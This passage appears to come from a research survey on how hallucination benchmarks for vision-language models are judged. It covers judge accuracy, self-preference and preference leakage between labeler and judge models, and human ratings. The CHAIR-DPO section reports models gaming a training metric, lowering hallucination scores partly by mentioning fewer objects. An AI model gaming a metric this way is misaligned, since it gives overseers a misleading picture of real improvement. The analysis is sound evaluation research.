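| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 15.1 | 105 | 3.7 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 8.5 | 81 | 3.1 | 11 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 10.9 | 56 | 4.4 | 23 |
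| Otter | 10.2 | 47 | 12.8 | 63 |

When only the prompt changes, the first model goes from worst of the four to second best. Otter writes more under the new prompt and drops from second place to last. A paper that compares a base model with its trained version under one prompt largely avoids this problem, but the size of the gain could still depend on the prompt if training changes how much the model writes in response. Object HalBench uses eight prompts, which makes its results somewhat less dependent on any one of them.

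### Why open questions agree less well with people

MMHal-Bench scores have almost the same correlation with scores from a reworded version of the test (0.883) as with scores from a plain repeat (0.883), so rewording adds no measurable disagreement beyond what comes from running the test twice. A model can't fall back on "yes" when a question is open, and a question like "What color is the bowl?" largely determines how long the answer will be.

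GAVIE scores vary more between repeat runs than scores on any other test in the table, because the judge may rate similar answers differently. LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked third of 20 models in the first run and outside the top five in the second.

Noise of this kind limits how closely a test can correlate with any other measure. If human scores were perfectly reliable, a test with reliability 0.88 could correlate with them at up to $\sqrt{0.88} = 0.94$. MMHal-Bench's correlation with human scores is 0.75, so random variation in the benchmark's scores can't explain all of the gap from perfect correlation.

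Yan and colleagues think the main reason is that current language models cannot grade the severity of hallucination consistently on a scale. Another possible reason is that the human raters marked only whether an answer contradicts the image, while MMHal-Bench's rating also rewards informative answers. Because of this difference, the two measures would not correlate perfectly even if both were perfectly accurate.

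HQH supports the first explanation to some extent. Its judge marks answers right or wrong and counts false claims instead of using a scale, and its criterion validity is 0.96. But HQH also has 4,000 questions to MMHal-Bench's 96, and people removed its faulty items, so the simpler judging task may not fully explain that result.

POPE's criterion validity of 0.96 shows that it scores its own questions accurately. This high agreement is unsurprising, because when a model writes only "yes" or "no", the scoring program and a human rater will rarely disagree unless a label is wrong. Some disagreement remains because certain models add an explanation that contradicts their correct answer. The correlation doesn't show that the answers predict what the model would write in a caption, and earlier sections showed that they often don't.

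All of these figures come from old models, such as BLIP2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and none come from the feedback-trained models discussed so far. The models also vary greatly in quality. On HQH, the share of answers with a hallucination ranges from 40% for Qwen-VL-7B to 86% for the weakest version of BLIP2. Ranking models that far apart is much easier than telling a base model from a trained version that is a few points better, so a benchmark with a high correlation here may still be unreliable for detecting the smaller difference.

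### How MMHal-Bench's judge grades an answer

As described earlier, MMHal-Bench's original judge, GPT-4, receives a reference answer and a list of objects instead of the image. Sun and colleagues also give it a definition of hallucination and five worked examples. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then picks a rating:

| Informativeness | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | 6 | – |
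| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

The worst answer without a hallucination therefore scores higher than the best answer with one. In one of the worked examples given to the judge, a model says that a photograph shows an airport but that it can't determine which one, although a sign reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". According to the example, this is not a hallucination, and failing to answer directly is acceptable. A model that declined to answer every one of the 96 questions could therefore average 3.0 with a hallucination rate of zero. The trained 7B model in *RLAIF-V* averages 2.95.

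That comparison raises the suspicion that training taught the model to evade questions, but the scale makes it possible to check. At equal informativeness, avoiding a hallucination is worth exactly three points. If $h$ is the hallucination rate, the average rating is

$$\text{rating} = 3(1-h) + I$$

where $I$ is the average number of points for informativeness. By Yu and colleagues' figures, the rating rose from 1.86 to 2.95 while $h$ fell from 63.5% to 32.3%. This gives $I = 0.77$ before training and 0.92 after. So the judge did not find the trained model's answers less informative on average, which counts against evasion as the main explanation. The calculation also means that the rating adds little independent evidence, since 0.94 of its 1.09-point rise comes directly from the lower hallucination rate.

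### What the judge cannot see

Suppose the photograph is the kitchen from earlier, the object names are "person", "table" and "cat", and the reference answer is that a woman sits at a kitchen table. One model mentions an oven, which is in the photograph, and another mentions a refrigerator, which isn't. The text given to the judge doesn't show which model is right. Sun and colleagues warn the judge that the reference may be incomplete. This may prevent some false alarms, but a judge that accepts objects it can't verify will also miss more real errors.

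For this reason, *RLHF-V* used human raters to measure the hallucination rate. *RLAIF-V*, by many of the same researchers, went back to GPT-4, so the two papers together give human and GPT-4 ratings for four models.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination: people, in *RLHF-V* (%) | GPT-4, in *RLAIF-V* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| RLHF-V | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1 | 38.5 |
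| GPT-4V | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The difference is at most about three points for three models, but almost 14 for Qwen-VL-Chat. According to the human raters, Qwen-VL-Chat and RLHF-V hallucinate equally often, while GPT-4 rated Qwen-VL-Chat much better. Qwen-VL-Chat's Object HalBench score also differs between the papers, so some of the gap may come from newly generated answers.

The 94% agreement that Sun and colleagues found in their own check comes from only two models, an early LLaVA and IDEFICS-80B, which hallucinated in 84% and 61% of their answers. A judge that called every answer a hallucination would have been right about 73% of the time. Scott's $\pi$ corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

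$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters gave verdicts at random, each verdict at its observed rate. With $p_e = 0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.6$, an agreement of 94% becomes a $\pi$ of about 0.85. That is still good agreement, so the check is sound, but newer models may make errors that are harder to catch with a short reference answer.

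### Giving the judge more information

Two obvious remedies are to use a fuller description or the image itself. Yu and colleagues chose a long description for RefoMB. To compare RefoMB with MMHal-Bench, they collected answers from six models, including both RLAIF-V models. They then drew 100 pairs of answers from each benchmark and had a person accept or reject the judge's decision on each pair.

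| Benchmark | First answer wins / loses / ties | Decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 38 / 28 / 34 | 85 of 100 |
| RefoMB | 45 / 46 / 9 | 96 of 100 |

A difference of 11 in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. Both rates may be too high, because people who have seen a plausible decision tend to accept it. Besides the fuller description, the benchmarks also differ in how they compare answers. RefoMB's judge compares two answers side by side, while MMHal-Bench's judge rates each one separately. With only seven possible ratings, a third of MMHal-Bench's pairs end in a tie.

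After noticing odd results on MMHal-Bench, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple checked the scores by hand and disagreed with 21 of 96 (*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, 2024). The judge, GPT-4, had missed hallucinations in some answers and penalized correct answers that contained more detail than the reference. The researchers then kept the prompt and the scale, but replaced the judge with GPT-4o and gave it the image. In their own comparison, the new scores matched human judgment better.

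LLaVA-1.6-7B, a stronger successor to LLaVA-1.5-7B, was trained on several kinds of preference data. In online DPO, the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B ranks new answers from the model being trained. Mixed DPO combines the resulting preference pairs with POVID's.

| Training of LLaVA-1.6-7B | Rating by GPT-4, text only | Rating by GPT-4o with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO on POVID's pairs | 3.16 | 3.07 |
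| Online DPO | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's rankings (VLFeedback) | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| DPO on human corrections (RLHF-V) | 3.15 | 3.26 |

Online and mixed DPO seem to have made the model slightly worse when the text-only judge scores it, but better when the other judge does. Mixed DPO goes from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.35. So the choice of judge can determine whether AI feedback appears to work.

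Much of this reversal comes from the untrained model's rating, which fell by 0.20 when the judge changed. That drop adds 0.20 to every gain measured against the untrained model. Over 96 questions, it amounts to 19 rating points, equivalent to six or seven answers moving from "no hallucination" to "hallucination". Without it, online DPO would show no gain, and mixed DPO would show a gain of 0.15.

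### Length and detail

Automatic judges may also reward longer answers, even when those answers contain no fewer hallucinations. Sun and colleagues suspected this when ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates general quality, from 86.3 to 93.4 while its MMHal-Bench rating stayed at 1.8. When they gave the reward model captions or other facts about the image, the MMHal-Bench rating rose to 2.1.

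Longer answers could score higher or lower on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues instruct the judge to encourage detailed analysis, and only a detailed answer can earn a 6. But each added detail may be wrong, or may be correct but missing from the reference answer. Amirloo and colleagues saw correct details penalized because the reference omitted them. A model that became more cautious would avoid such penalties, so a text-only judge may exaggerate the benefit of caution.

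### How accurate are newer judges?

Judges do very well when given a short, correct answer. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) gave its judge the true answer to each question about an image, and one of its authors accepted 718 of 719 decisions, though that author could see the judge's label. *VisionThink* (2025) used a text-only judge that marks answers right or wrong, and found no mistakes in 1,000 cases. It also reports that text-only judges were more accurate than judges given the image. In *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests models on long documents with images, the chance-corrected agreement between the judge and three human raters reached 0.94 for correctness.

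These are comparisons of one text with another, which language models are good at. Finding the false parts of a free description is much harder. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report on a competition in which 27 teams tried to mark hallucinated passages in answers about images. The answers came from newer models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, along with some that people wrote with deliberate errors. Three people had annotated each one. For an answer in which people marked the characters $R$ and a system marked $\hat R$, the overlap score is

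$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap \hat R|}{|R \cup \hat R|}$$

The best systems averaged 0.51 across four languages, meaning that about half of the text marked by either people or the system was marked by both. The score drops when the boundaries differ, even if the system has found the error. If people mark "a refrigerator stands by the wall" and the system marks only "a refrigerator", it scores 0.42. People also disagree with one another, and $R$ includes everything that any one of the three marked. Even so, 0.51 is far from the near-perfect agreement on short answers. Most teams used open models of moderate size, so the best judges of late 2026 may do better.

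Other results on open-ended material are similarly modest. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had judges pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The best models of late 2024 were right 72% of the time overall and about 87% on image questions that have definite answers. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) tests a wider range of tasks, including image editing. Its judge agreed with people on 66.5% of 415 image items, but $\pi$ was only 0.28 because both called roughly half of the outputs correct and would often have agreed by chance.

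Some researchers check a judge against other judges, which is cheaper than paying people. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) did this for hallucinations about satellite and aerial images. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max each matched the labels derived from the other judges more than 90% of the time, and Gemini-3-pro did so 79% of the time. The judges ranked in the same order when compared with human annotations.

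Agreement between AI judges doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) scores office work done by AI agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge. On visual material, Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with GPT-5.4's but −0.26 with human raters'. On text, Sonnet's correlation with human raters was 0.79. The human comparison did not concern hallucination, and it used only 24 items of each kind, so the negative sign means little.

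### Scores that change with the judge's version

MMHal-Bench specifies GPT-4 as its judge, but "GPT-4" has referred to several models. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), the same text answers from the same model averaged 3.36 when GPT-4 scored them and 2.48 when GPT-4 Turbo did, a drop of 26%. The paper notes that OpenAI can change a model without users knowing, which would make all earlier scores obsolete. It favors comparing two answers over scoring each one alone, because there is no objective reason to give an answer a 3 instead of a 4.

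Changing the judge model can change rankings as well as scores. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a test of role-play in text, GPT-3.5 ranked first of three models on one measure when GPT-4 was the judge, but last when GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o was. Those two judges also ranked different models first. *MMBench-Video* (2024), which tests models with questions about video, found that GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than GPT-4 when used as a judge. Its scores also varied more between versions and were further from human ratings.

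MMHal-Bench scores also differ between papers. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF scores 2.53 in Sun and colleagues' paper and 2.02 in *RLAIF-V*. The difference could come from the version of the judge or from the settings each team used to generate the answers. It is about half a point, which is larger than all but one of the gains in Amirloo and colleagues' table. Comparing a base model with a trained model is only safe if the same team scores both with the same version of the judge.

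### How judge errors change a measured gain

Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of the answers that really contain a hallucination and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true hallucination rate is $h$, the measured rate is

$$\hat h = s\,h + f\,(1-h) = f + (s-f)\,h$$

If a judge catches a fraction $s$ of hallucinations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of clean answers, and both rates are the same before and after training, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $s-f$. With $s=0.85$ and $f=0.15$, the measured gain is 0.7 times the true gain, so training looks less effective than it is.

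The more serious problem is that $s$ and $f$ may change with training. The trained model's remaining errors may be subtler, so the judge misses more of them. Or the model may give more detail than the reference answers contain, so the judge raises more false alarms. In the following examples, the judge starts with $s = 85\%$ and $f = 15\%$.

| Judge after training | True rate, before → after (%) | Measured rate, before → after (%) | True gain | Measured gain |
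|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 → 30 | 57 → 36 | 30 | 21 |
| Catches only 60% of hallucinations | 60 → 30 | 57 → 28.5 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Wrongly flags 30% of clean answers | 60 → 30 | 57 → 46.5 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Catches only 60% of hallucinations | 60 → 60 | 57 → 42 | 0 | 15 |

In the last row, the benchmark shows a 15-point gain even though the model has not improved. Something similar may have happened with Qwen-VL-Chat, which GPT-4 scored 12.5 points higher than RLHF-V although human raters found no difference.

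RLAIF-V's measured gain on MMHal-Bench is larger, at 31 points. If the model had not improved at all, the judge in this example would have to fall from detecting 85% of hallucinations to only about a third to produce that gain. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with the fact that a person accepted 85 of the 100 decisions they checked, some of which were about RLAIF-V's own answers. Judge error could explain much of the gain, but probably not all of it.

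## When the same kind of model labels the training data and scores the results

A judge distorts a measured gain most when it makes different mistakes on a model's answers before and after training, and a judge that resembles the labeler could do this. Training teaches the model to write answers the labeler accepts. If the judge accepts the same kinds of answers, the score can rise even when the answers match the image no better. This concern applies to many published results, because GPT-4 scores MMHal-Bench, and GPT-4 or a closely related model also helped make much of the training data.

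### Four links between training and scoring

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| One model both labels and judges | No clear case among the training papers discussed above |
| Labeler and judge belong to one family | Silkie: GPT-4V labels, GPT-4 judges |
| The judge's family wrote the reference text | RefoMB: GPT-4V drafts the descriptions, GPT-4 judges |
| The metric is the training reward | CHAIR-DPO: CHAIR ranks the training answers and scores the result |

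*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collected about 80,000 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of twelve, answer each one. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image. *Silkie* then paired the answers, marked the one with the higher average rating as preferred, and trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO. The trained model's MMHal-Bench score, which GPT-4 assigns, was 3.02, up from 2.89 before training.

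GPT-4V was one of the twelve models in the pool, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.59 for faithfulness. No other model averaged more than 3.63. GPT-4V was probably the best model in the pool, so the gap doesn't prove favoritism. But Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may be biased toward detailed answers and answers that share its own characteristics. In a check on 100 comparisons, people agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time.

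Training data that looks neutral can also depend on a model from the same family as the scorer. The RLAIF-V table lists HA-DPO and POVID as trained on pairs built by rule, but *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) lists both as relying on GPT-4.

In RefoMB, the link is the reference text, which GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted and people then corrected. If GPT-4V overlooked an object and no person added it, a model that mentions the object may lose points for a hallucination. The judge will also accept answers that mention an object GPT-4V invented if nobody removed it from the reference. Both mistakes favor GPT-4V, which is the rival in every comparison, and models that answer like it.

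### How shared errors inflate a score

If the labeler mistakes a white cabinet in the kitchen photograph for a refrigerator, it will accept the refrigerator in captions A and B, and training won't discourage the error. A judge that makes the same mistake won't count the refrigerator as a hallucination.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model makes 100 false claims. The labeler catches a share $s$ of them, and training removes a share $r$ of those it catches and none of the others. The judge catches a share $a$ of the errors that the labeler catches and a share $b$ of those that it misses. The true fall in hallucination is $rs$, but the fall that the judge measures is

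$$F = \frac{r\,s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

With $s = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, training removes 56 of the 100 errors. Except for the perfect judge, each of the following judges detects 70% of the original errors.

| Judge | Errors counted before | Errors counted after | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 44 | 56% |
| Misses errors independently of the labeler | 70 | 31 | 56% |
| Shares some of the labeler's blind spots ($a=0.85$, $b=0.35$) | 70 | 22 | 68% |
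| Has exactly the labeler's blind spots ($a=1$, $b=0$) | 70 | 14 | 80% |

The last judge correctly counts 56 removed errors (70 minus 14). But it misses the 30 errors that neither model can detect, which makes the trained model appear to make far fewer errors than it does.

If the labeler and the judge mistake the same true details for errors, the scores can overstate how many errors training removed. For example, if the labeler wrongly rejects a mention of a cat that is in the image, training teaches the model to leave the cat out, and a judge that makes the same mistake counts the omission as an improvement. The trained model may also make more false claims of the kind that the labeler and the judge both accept.

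Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on errors about two percentage points more often.

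Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it sometimes overrated models from its own company by more. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong. This pattern alone would make a gain from training look smaller, because the judge would overrate the model less after it improved. Shared errors can exaggerate a gain only if training also makes the model's remaining errors more like the judge's, as in the table above.

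### Preference leakage in language models

The most direct experiments on related labelers and judges use text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

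Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i = (W_{ii}+W_{ij})/2$ be that student's average under the two judges. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%. For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini. It was about zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so using the same model for both training data and judging does not always produce a measurable bias.

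Further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data, and how the student learned.

| Relation and training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Data from a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
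| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |
| Same model, DPO on its preferences | 5.2% |

The DPO result matters most here because it is the only one in which the related model supplied preferences instead of complete answers. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other. Choosing between two existing answers seems to pass on much less of a model's style than writing them does.

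Much of the leakage comes from style. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers in a neutral style, the leakage score between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. It should therefore affect judgments of whether a photograph contains a refrigerator less than judgments of whether a description is informative.

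The leakage score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is wrong. A smaller check used comparisons that people had already judged, each including a student model of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favored its student was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly judged against it. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

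A judge from another company is no guarantee of independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of judges choosing between two text answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

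$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. The correlation may therefore depend more on the judges' general ability than on who made them, although Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

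### Judges that can see the image

Vision-language judges also tend to favor their own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had each of twelve models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored every caption, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

A model may rate its own captions highly because they are good. Koyama and colleagues therefore rescaled each judge's scores to remove differences in strictness, then rescaled the scores each captioning model received to remove differences in quality. A positive result means a judge rates a model's captions more favorably than the other judges do. All twelve models had positive results for their own captions, both with and without references.

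In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges scored this caption lower than usual. Gemini gave it the maximum of 1.0, compared with an average of 0.76 for its own captions.

Models sometimes favor related models too. LLaVA-1.5-13B favored two later LLaVA models, which inherited parts of its training. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores they gave one another were positive. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favored each other.

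These results don't show how many points the favoritism adds. The second scaling step divides by the spread among judges, so a small difference can look large if the other judges nearly agree. The highest possible result with twelve judges is a little over 3, and InternVL2.5-8B reached 3.02 for its own captions. That makes it an extreme outlier among the judges, but its raw preference could still be modest. This part of the study also had no human ratings to show which judge was right.

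The favoritism may disappear when answers are short and factual. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in vision-language models, compared a Qwen judge with a GPT judge. The Qwen judge scored answers from Qwen models 3.0 points higher than the GPT judge did, and answers from other models 2.7 points higher. On 484 answers that people had also checked, it wrongly accepted 29 and wrongly rejected 2, so it was too lenient, but about equally so for both groups. This fits the finding from text that leakage is weakest when questions have a definite answer.

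Neither study trained a model on a judge's preferences and then tested whether the judge overrated that model. For vision-language models trained on AI feedback, the best available check is to compare the gains that GPT-4 measured with those that people measured.

### Comparing GPT-4's gains with people's gains

Let $J$ be the hallucination rate according to the judge and $H$ the rate according to people. The difference in gains is

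$$D = (J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}}) - (H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}})$$

If a family link inflates scores, $D$ should be higher for models whose labeler is related to the judge. The RLAIF-V table gives hallucination rates as judged by GPT-4 on MMHal-Bench and by humans on MHumanEval, a larger set. It also covers three methods that use no labeler: VCD, *Less is More* and OPERA, which adds a penalty to the model's word scores.

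| Model | Source of feedback | Gain according to GPT-4 | Gain according to people | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | GPT-4V | 6.2 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| HA-DPO | rules, with help from GPT-4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | −10.6 |
| POVID | rules, with help from GPT-4 | 7.3 | −0.7 | 8.0 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 31.2 | 22.6 | 8.6 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | itself | 4.2 | 17.1 | −12.9 |
| VCD | none | 9.3 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
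| OPERA | none | 9.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| *Less is More* | none | 13.5 | 3.4 | 10.1 |

Silkie shows no inflation, although its labeler and judge are both GPT-4 models. RLAIF-V 7B, whose labeler comes from another model family, has the larger excess under GPT-4. The three methods without a labeler have similar values, which suggests that this excess has little to do with the labeler. Six of the eight models are also built on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so if GPT-4 had flagged five fewer of that base model's 96 answers, $D$ would drop by about five points for all six.

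The two tests also use partly different questions. MHumanEval has 146 items, 96 from MMHal-Bench and 50 detailed descriptions from Object HalBench. By the published rates, people found hallucinations in 98 of LLaVA's 146 answers before RLAIF-V training and 65 after, a drop of 33. Yu and colleagues don't say how much of that drop came from the descriptions.

On the 96 shared questions, GPT-4 counted 30 fewer hallucinated answers. If descriptions made up only 3 of the 33 fewer that people counted, people and GPT-4 agree exactly. If descriptions made up 22, as the fall on Object HalBench would suggest, people counted 11 fewer on the shared questions, and GPT-4 overstated the gain by 20 points. The real number is probably in between, because people count every kind of error in a description and Object HalBench counts only false objects. For Silkie, the same reasoning gives an overstatement of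 about three points instead of none.

The small number of questions also limits what these results can show. Silkie's gain under GPT-4 comes from a net change of six answers. If the four rates behind its $D$ came from independent samples, the 95% interval would run from about −18 to 17 points. That interval is rough because the questions overlap, but a bias as small as the DPO result in *Preference Leakage* would be undetectable.

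Even for RLAIF-V 7B, it is doubtful that the labeler and the judge are unrelated. Li, Xie and colleagues note that LLaVA models learned from instruction data that GPT-4 wrote, so the labeler was trained partly on output from the judge's model family. LLaVA-1.5-7B had also learned from such data before the feedback training, so subtracting its score would cancel some of any resulting favoritism.

The *Silkie* paper has two comparisons that avoid the mismatch between question sets. In the first, one version of the model was trained on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always preferred. If GPT-4 gave higher scores to GPT-4V's style, this version should have done especially well on MMHal-Bench. It scored 2.81, below both Silkie (3.02) and the original model (2.89). In the second, Li, Xie and colleagues trained on either 1,400 pairs labeled by GPT-4V or a similar number corrected by people. MMHal-Bench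 scores improved with the human corrections but stayed about the same with GPT-4V's labels. Similarly, when Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, human corrections led to better scores than GPT-4V's labels from both of their GPT judges.

The scores could still be biased toward answers that GPT-4 finds informative. In the RLAIF-V table, Silkie's MMHal-Bench rating is 0.43 points above its base model's. By the formula given earlier, 0.19 points of that gain come from fewer hallucinations and 0.24 from greater informativeness. Silkie's training rewarded helpfulness, so the gain in informativeness may be real, but informativeness is also the more subjective part of the rating, where leakage would be strongest.

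### Do human-written facts protect the judge?

A judge model that is given facts written by people has less need to rely on its own assumptions. MMHal-Bench's reference answers provide this safeguard, and RefoMB's corrected descriptions partly do. It works only for claims that the facts cover, and MMHal-Bench's reference answers leave out much of each picture.

Human-written reference captions had mixed effects in Koyama and colleagues' experiment. With them, GPT-4o's preference for its own captions fell from 1.08 to 0.55 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 1.12 to 0.49, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 1.26 to 2.36. The references were about eleven words long, so they left out much of each photograph. RefoMB's 700-word descriptions should constrain a judge far more.

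Silkie's RefoMB results also show no sign that the benchmark's links to GPT-4V helped it. On the 99 development questions, Silkie's win rate for trustworthiness was 38.9%, slightly below its base model's 40.9%. Its overall win rate, which includes helpfulness, rose from 17.7% to 21.2%. Each difference is only two to four questions, but a strong bias toward models that learned from GPT-4V should have raised both win rates.

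### Metrics without a judge

The better defense is that scores also improve on benchmarks where no model judges what is true, so a judge's favoritism can't explain those gains. Silkie's false-object rate on Object HalBench fell from 40.4% to 27.1%. Its score also rose by 6.9% on the perception part of MME, a set of yes/no questions with fixed answers. In Alqahtani and colleagues' experiments, GPT and Gemini models approved the training pairs, and captions improved on AMBER, which doesn't use a model as a judge.

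But they don't confirm the size of the gains measured with GPT-4, because they cover different errors. They also don't show that the model sees better, since it can also improve its caption scores by leaving things out. And if the metric was used as the training reward, the test isn't independent even without a judge.

This is the case with CHAIR-DPO. Compagnoni and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write two answers to each prompt. DETR, an object detector trained on COCO, listed which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRi became the preferred one. They discarded ties, which made up nearly 90% of the pairs. They also chose the final version of the model by its CHAIRi on 500 held-out examples. This reward would rank kitchen caption C above B and B above A, although C mentions only the woman and the table.

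Lowering $\beta$, the strength of the DPO penalty, lets the model go further in pursuit of the reward.

| Training | CHAIRi on COCO (%) | CHAIR on AMBER (%) | Coverage on AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 7.6 | 51.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 5.8 | 3.8 | 48.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 4.4 | 3.2 | 47.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.6 | 3.0 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement carries over to AMBER, which has different photographs and a longer list of objects. At $\beta = 0.2$, CHAIR falls by 74% on COCO and 61% on AMBER, so the model did not merely learn to avoid COCO's 80 object names. But AMBER uses nearly the same formula, and a model can also improve its score there by mentioning fewer objects. Optimizing the reward harder, by lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2, reduces CHAIRi on COCO by another 38% but CHAIR on AMBER by only 21%, while coverage drops by two more points.

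In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Hansang Lee tested the released model and confirmed its low hallucination rates, 3.9% on COCO and 3.1% on AMBER, although early stopping reproduces most of both gains. Results on general benchmarks, which are unrelated to the reward, were mixed. With $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained one point on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and lost 1.7 points on AI2D, a test of reading diagrams. LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer model trained the same way, lost 2.6 points on MMMU and 2.8 on AI2D, even though its CHAIRi on COCO fell from 14.4% to 3.1%.

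## Human ratings of models trained on AI feedback

Human raters who look at the image can check everything in an answer, including colors, positions and objects missing from a benchmark's list. For models trained on AI feedback, most human ratings come from MHumanEval, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *RLHF-V* and used again in *RLAIF-V*.

### How MHumanEval works

MHumanEval's 146 prompts consist of 50 from Object HalBench, which request detailed descriptions, and 96 questions from MMHal-Bench. For *RLHF-V*, people marked the false passages in each answer and sorted them into objects, positions, numbers and other errors. For *RLAIF-V*, people recorded only whether each answer contained any hallucination, which cost less. The main score in both papers is the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

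Yu and colleagues describe the test without giving the number of raters, how often the raters agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each answer. Raters who know which model is the new one may look less carefully for its mistakes. The published rates also combine descriptions and short questions, so they don't show which of the two improved.

Some of the scores seem to come from different rating sessions. GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat, RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF have the same human scores in both papers, although Qwen-VL-Chat's Object HalBench rate changed from 43.8% to 40.4%. Yu and colleagues probably reused the 2023 ratings. If the later raters were more lenient, the newer models would look better than they are. The claim that the 12B RLAIF-V model (35.6%) hallucinates less than GPT-4V (45.9%) depends on such a comparison. LLaVA-1.5 7B isn't in the 2023 paper, so comparing its scores before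 and after training should be safer.

### A smaller fall than on Object HalBench

Human raters found hallucinations in 67.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers before RLAIF-V training and 44.5% after it (98 and 65 answers). That is a relative fall of 33.7%, compared with 80.7% on Object HalBench. For the 12B model, the relative fall was 32.4% in the human ratings and 76.8% on Object HalBench.

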